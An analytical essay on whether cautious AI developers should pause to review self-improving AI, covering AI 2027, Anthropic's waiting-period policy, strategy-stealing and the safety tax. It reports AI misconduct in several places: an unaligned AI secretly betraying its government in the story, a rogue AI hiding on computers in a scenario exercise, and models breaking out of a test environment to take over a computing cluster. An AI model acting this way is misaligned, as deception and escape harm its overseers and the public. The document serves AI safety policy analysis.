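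OpenBrain regains its lead by getting more chips. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government emergency powers over industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's speeds it up 150-fold. American cyberattacks are also slowing DeepCent by 40%.

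Davidson and Houlden's equation gives a rough estimate of how much review time those chips allow. Suppose both companies have equally good software and an unreviewed doubling on OpenBrain's chips takes 0.375 months. With twice as many chips as DeepCent, OpenBrain could spend about six days reviewing each doubling and still keep pace. With five times as many, it could spend almost 19 days. But the time available for review shrinks as the loop gets faster. If AI sped up software progress 200 times, as it does at OpenBrain by February, a fivefold advantage in chips would allow about 18 hours of review per doubling.

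At that stage, OpenBrain's people closely study only the first two replacement models. After that, each model helps to check its successor while people read experiment reports and safety cases. By April, almost half a million AI researchers are working at 40 times human speed, and the human safety team can't keep up. AI has written most of the safety case for the new superintelligent model, Safer-4. Some of the team beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind. The story therefore mainly describes a single long pause followed by much lighter checks.

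Several other assumptions help OpenBrain:

- The government can move most of the country's AI computing to one company within weeks. In an earlier chapter, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that this would be a huge political and legal nightmare if the companies' chief executives resisted.
- Hundreds of outside experts, with AI doing most of the intellectual work, solve the main safety problem in about a month. Safer-2 is both easier to trust and more capable than Safer-1, so the cost in speed is temporary.
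- DeepCent can no longer steal models, because both sides now have very strong security.
- There is only one serious foreign rival, and it has a tenth of the world's computing power.

If the safety work had taken six months, DeepCent would have had about four more months with the better AI, and OpenBrain's extra chips might have come too late. If China had had as many chips as the merged American project, the merger would have given OpenBrain no speed advantage.

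Even with these assumptions, OpenBrain's lead doesn't end the race in the story. DeepCent, the challenger that skipped the checks, nearly keeps up but loses control of its AI, which it never managed to align. In July 2028, the United States and China agree to replace their AI chips with ones that can run only AI that obeys a treaty. DeepCent's AI secretly helps arrange the deal and betrays the Chinese government.

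## Whether the cautious developer should accept the delay

Each reviewed round uses time that a rival could spend catching up. The argument for refusing the delay goes like this:

1. Review costs more speed as AI improves.
2. Some challenger will skip it.
3. That challenger will have a strong research loop and enough chips to run it.
4. The leader will not use its lead in time to stop the challenger.
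5. So the leader loses its lead, and the most capable AI belongs to whoever checked least.

If all of this is right, a careful developer makes the world less safe by checking. The argument fails if any of the first four steps is wrong, although the developer would still need a good use for the extra time.

### Checking without stopping research

Review slows development much less if the previous system continues the research in the meantime. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would adopt a version of this, waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times reported that the delay could grow over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026).

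Amodei wants the law to require something similar of every leading developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists a speed limit on self-improvement among five principles for legislation. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make it much longer, according to the details Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

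An older system does research only a little more slowly. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, a system one doubling behind works at about 81% of the pace. The next table uses that equation to compare a full stop with a wait. It gives the speed of a challenger with the same chips and no review as a multiple of the cautious developer's speed. The figures are rough estimates, not taken from a published paper, and assume a steady pace and a wait before every improvement.

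| Initial speed-up | Research stops for 14 days per doubling | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 8 | 2.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 32 | 5.9 times | 1.8 times | 3.5 times | 4.4 times |

At a speed-up of 8, waiting 90 days slows the developer about as much as stopping for 14 days. The slowdown still grows as AI gets faster, so the first step of the argument holds, but a 14-day wait slows the developer far less than a 14-day stop.

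Lifland estimates the delay with the AI Futures Project's own model. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimates for the longer wait assume a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Even so, 3.5 to 5 months is about as long as the four-month gap between the best closed and open models, so a rival with equal chips that ignored the rule could erase a lead of that size.

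Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this sets the company back only two or three days, because its other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

A waiting period also gives reviewers time without guaranteeing an effective review. Two weeks is too short for an audit that takes months, and it does little to help reviewers catch a model that recognizes when it is being tested. The proposed rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone would have to decide when several small improvements add up to a significant one.

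### Whether a rival would skip the check

Anthropic changed its position on pausing alone in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Semafor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*) and Transformer (*The end of voluntary pauses*) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

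For a single company, pausing only when it has a significant lead is a reasonable response to the argument against restraint, since only a company with a lead can use it for safety work. But if every company followed this rule, it could prevent any of them from pausing. Suppose three companies are within a few weeks of one another. None has a significant lead, so none pauses, even if all three would like everyone to stop.

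In June Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company could pause alone right away, but it thought this would accomplish much less, because it would mainly change which developer was ahead. A wider pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

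In July, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. The companies wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party.

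Amodei went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has, so the evaluators can check whether the company keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed unilaterally to giving outside evaluators this access.

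Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, also endorsed the call. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. The research loop would then continue at full speed inside each company.

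Gordon Goldstein, who writes on technology and security for the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees with Anthropic's warning but doubts that coordination will work. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), he points out that arms control treaties took decades to build and that a pause would need physical checks throughout the chip supply chain. He also notes that the word "China" never appears in Anthropic's June analysis, although a global pause is impossible without Beijing. His claim that AI development will go from taking months to taking "literally seconds" is much less convincing, because experiments and training runs take time to run on the hardware.

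The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, reacted badly to Amodei's plan for a slowdown. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Alberto concluded that the slowdown would not happen. Trump did sign an accord with six technology companies at the end of September, but it is voluntary. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

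Some observers also question Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that days before its June report, the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The timing is a reason to look at what the company gives up as well as what it says. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait gives up only a little speed.

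Amodei tells people who expect a race that careful companies can change the others. Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made the difference. He says rivals almost always become much more interested in that practice after a few candidates do this. OpenAI's quick promise to match the evaluators is consistent with his claim, but the promise slows OpenAI only a little. A long waiting period would be a harder test of the claim. For now, a cautious developer should expect some rival to skip the check unless a law prevents it.

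### Whether that rival would have enough chips

A challenger needs more chips to keep pace if the cautious developer's older system keeps working during the wait. With a 14-day wait per doubling and a speed-up of 8, the challenger needs 26% as many chips as the cautious developer if work stops, and the same equation gives about 70% if the older system continues. At a speed-up of 32, the share rises from 5% to nearly 40%.

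Most of the challengers that could meet this requirement are other leading American companies, which an American law could bind. A rogue AI would ignore the law but would probably have very few chips. The hard cases are a state that can pool its data centers and an AI system that secretly uses its own developer's chips.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures to stop rivals from training on American models' answers without permission. Goldstein thinks that the American advantage depends mainly on access to computing power and that China is determined to remove that advantage. Export controls could therefore protect a lead for a few years without making it permanent.

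People who describe China's distance from the frontier differently may not disagree much about the distance itself. Alberto thinks China is so far behind that the West could slow down without losing its dominance. Lifland thinks the American lead is nowhere near long enough for the many years of slowdown he wants. A lead of several months could be long enough for the waits that Amodei proposes and still be much too short for Lifland.

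A strong self-improvement loop would make any of these rivals more dangerous, and the evidence that today's loop is weak is too uncertain for the developer to rely on.

### Using the lead before it disappears

The leader could also use its lead for defense. In a guest post for Noahpinion, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, point out that developers can use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have one as good. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the company's program for this work. Fixing them then became the slow step, so a leader's software can be several doublings ahead while the people it protects are still installing updates.

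Defense is harder in biology. AI can already design working viral genomes, and Fist and Khan warn that people may not be able to develop or distribute protection before an attack. A lead would help there mainly if the developer or a government used it to stop dangerous models from spreading.

A rogue AI that escapes may be very hard to remove. In a scenario exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, an AI went obviously rogue, and the players took a few months to shut down AI systems all over the world. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players had switched off every AI that might have competed with it. Most of them agreed that it would probably outmaneuver everyone else.

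An exercise like this shows what the players found plausible, and the result depended on how clever they assumed the rogue was. With only a few computers, the rogue would have had almost no chips for AI research, so it would have had to win by deception and hacking at its existing level of ability. Still, a cautious developer can learn from the players' mistake. A review rule should stop an unchecked system from building its successor, but it should not switch off the checked systems that protect everyone else.

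The time to prepare may be short. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the Internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a leader that waits for clear evidence of a rogue before building defenses will start too late.

### Whether aligned AI can copy the rival's strategy

Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and a rogue AI controls 1%. If people have AI that is aligned and equally good at strategy, they can divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the rogue, and have every group copy what the rogue does. They should then expect to end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

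In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a comparable strategy that wins about as much flexible influence, meaning influence that is useful for many different goals. The name comes from a proof that the second player cannot have a winning strategy in certain games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

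If the assumption holds, a careful majority does not need to fear a reckless minority, and the argument against restraint is much weaker. But one strategy open to the minority is building successors without checking them. The people in the example want AI that stays under their control, and if they copy this strategy, after a few rounds their AI may be fast but no longer aligned.

Wei Dai, who often writes about AI safety, raised a broader version of this problem in the comments. He saw a basic tension between respecting people's present preferences, including their wish to correct the AI, and winning a competition. People cannot copy a strategy they don't understand. If the AI does only what they understand and approve, it will repeat their mistakes, and a rival can exploit them.

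Christiano replied that the AI would follow the preferences people would have after careful reflection. A person might want the AI to gain resources for them and leave them in control of those resources, but not know which ones to gain. The AI would judge that with the help of a still more capable overseer. Dai found this confusing, and suspected that Christiano assumed narrow preferences when arguing that the AI was safe and much broader ones when arguing that it could compete.

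For the research loop, the disagreement is about who can check a successor. People who reflected carefully would presumably want fast self-improvement if each new system were reliably on their side. If trustworthy AI reviewers could establish that in an hour, the cautious developer could move nearly as fast as the challenger. If only people could do it, and they needed two weeks, the developer could match that speed only by giving up the check that keeps its AI aligned.

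A rogue AI also loses if its successor has different goals, so one that plans ahead would want to check each successor. It could do this at machine speed and without anyone's approval, but it would not necessarily have a reliable method. Self-improvement without human review might therefore be slower than it looks when the rival cares what it is building. A reckless company that never considers the problem would not slow down for this reason.

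People with 99% of the chips would not need to copy the rogue exactly, either, and would do better to pool their chips than to split into 99 groups. By Davidson and Houlden's equation, their research would then be about 16 times faster than the rogue's. Stopping for a 14-day review slows the leader by at most 5.9 times in the table above, so they would stay ahead despite the review.

Strategy-stealing works less well when an attack helps only the attacker. A rogue AI that doesn't need people could release an engineered virus, and people would gain nothing by copying it. Christiano also worried that not everyone would try to stay in control. Some might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea, which would shrink the careful majority without any contest.

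### Saving review for the dangerous stretch

People who study AI safety sometimes call the cost of staying safe a safety tax. It is the share of effort a developer has to put into safety to keep the risk down to a given level. One account of how the tax changes as AI improves goes like this:

- It is low for AI at around the human level. Such a system would have trouble building its own power base or running a secret research laboratory, and a company that scanned its own systems would probably find one that tried to steer the company from inside.
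- It is highest when AI is somewhat or moderately better than people. The AI can then do great harm, and research on capabilities may have sped up more than research on safety, partly because capabilities are easier to measure.
- It falls again by the time AI is far better than people. By then, AI and people may have worked out how to build minds that are safe by design and need little supervision.

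If this is right, a developer could check lightly at first, carefully during the dangerous stretch and lightly again afterward. But review also slows the developer most during that stretch. By the multipliers behind *AI 2027*, a rival with superintelligent AI researchers could do as much research during a two-week review as humans without AI would do in nearly ten years.

But a two-week review takes two weeks at every stage. In the earlier example of a follower 100 days behind with equal chips, the leader can stop for 100 days in total before the follower catches up, which is enough time for seven two-week reviews, early or late. With r at 1.3, however, the lead in doublings is about five times as large by day 600 as at the start. A leader that saved its reviews would enter the dangerous stretch far ahead, with much better AI for defense, while one that had already used them would enter it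 level with its rival. Each review gives up more doublings as progress speeds up, which is a reason to save time early on, not to skip the checks when they matter most.

A plan to save deep review for the dangerous stretch depends on knowing when that stretch begins. If software doubles every 11 days, a developer that waits for test results could be several weeks into the stretch before it has the review staff ready. Flaws from the unreviewed early rounds could also carry over, so a deep check at the start would have to cover everything the earlier systems built.

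The early stage may not be very safe, either. The low safety tax at the human level assumes that companies watch their own systems closely. Fist and Khan report that before the attack on Hugging Face, unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment and take over one of the company's computing clusters. Those models were far from able to run the whole research loop. The safety tax account is one person's tentative judgment, with no measurements behind it. This incident suggests that even light early checks would have to be serious.

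### How much time would help

A developer also needs to know what it would do with the time. Amodei thinks the flaw in the 2023 calls for a pause was that models then could hardly deceive anyone or act in the world, so developers could have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks current models offer almost endless insight into what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

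He still opposes a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland disagrees about the time needed and the method. He thinks it will take many years to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would restart research as slowly as possible without losing and look for ways to slow China down. He would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than block a model until its developer shows it is safe, because nobody can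 yet assess a model's risk well enough to avoid disputes.

Fist and Khan look for ways to reduce what a developer loses by accepting the delay. They would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encourage companies to move staff and chips from those into defense, safety and useful products. A company that used those chips to sell more AI services would slow its research but not necessarily lose revenue. The Institute for Progress also recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Fist and Khan also want to extend the American lead, and a reader objected that this could mean continuing the research their plan might have to slow.

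The measures companies have adopted so far would each provide less time than Amodei says would help. By Lifland's estimates, the 60-to-90-day rule would also provide too little, unless the agency in charge used its power to lengthen the wait.
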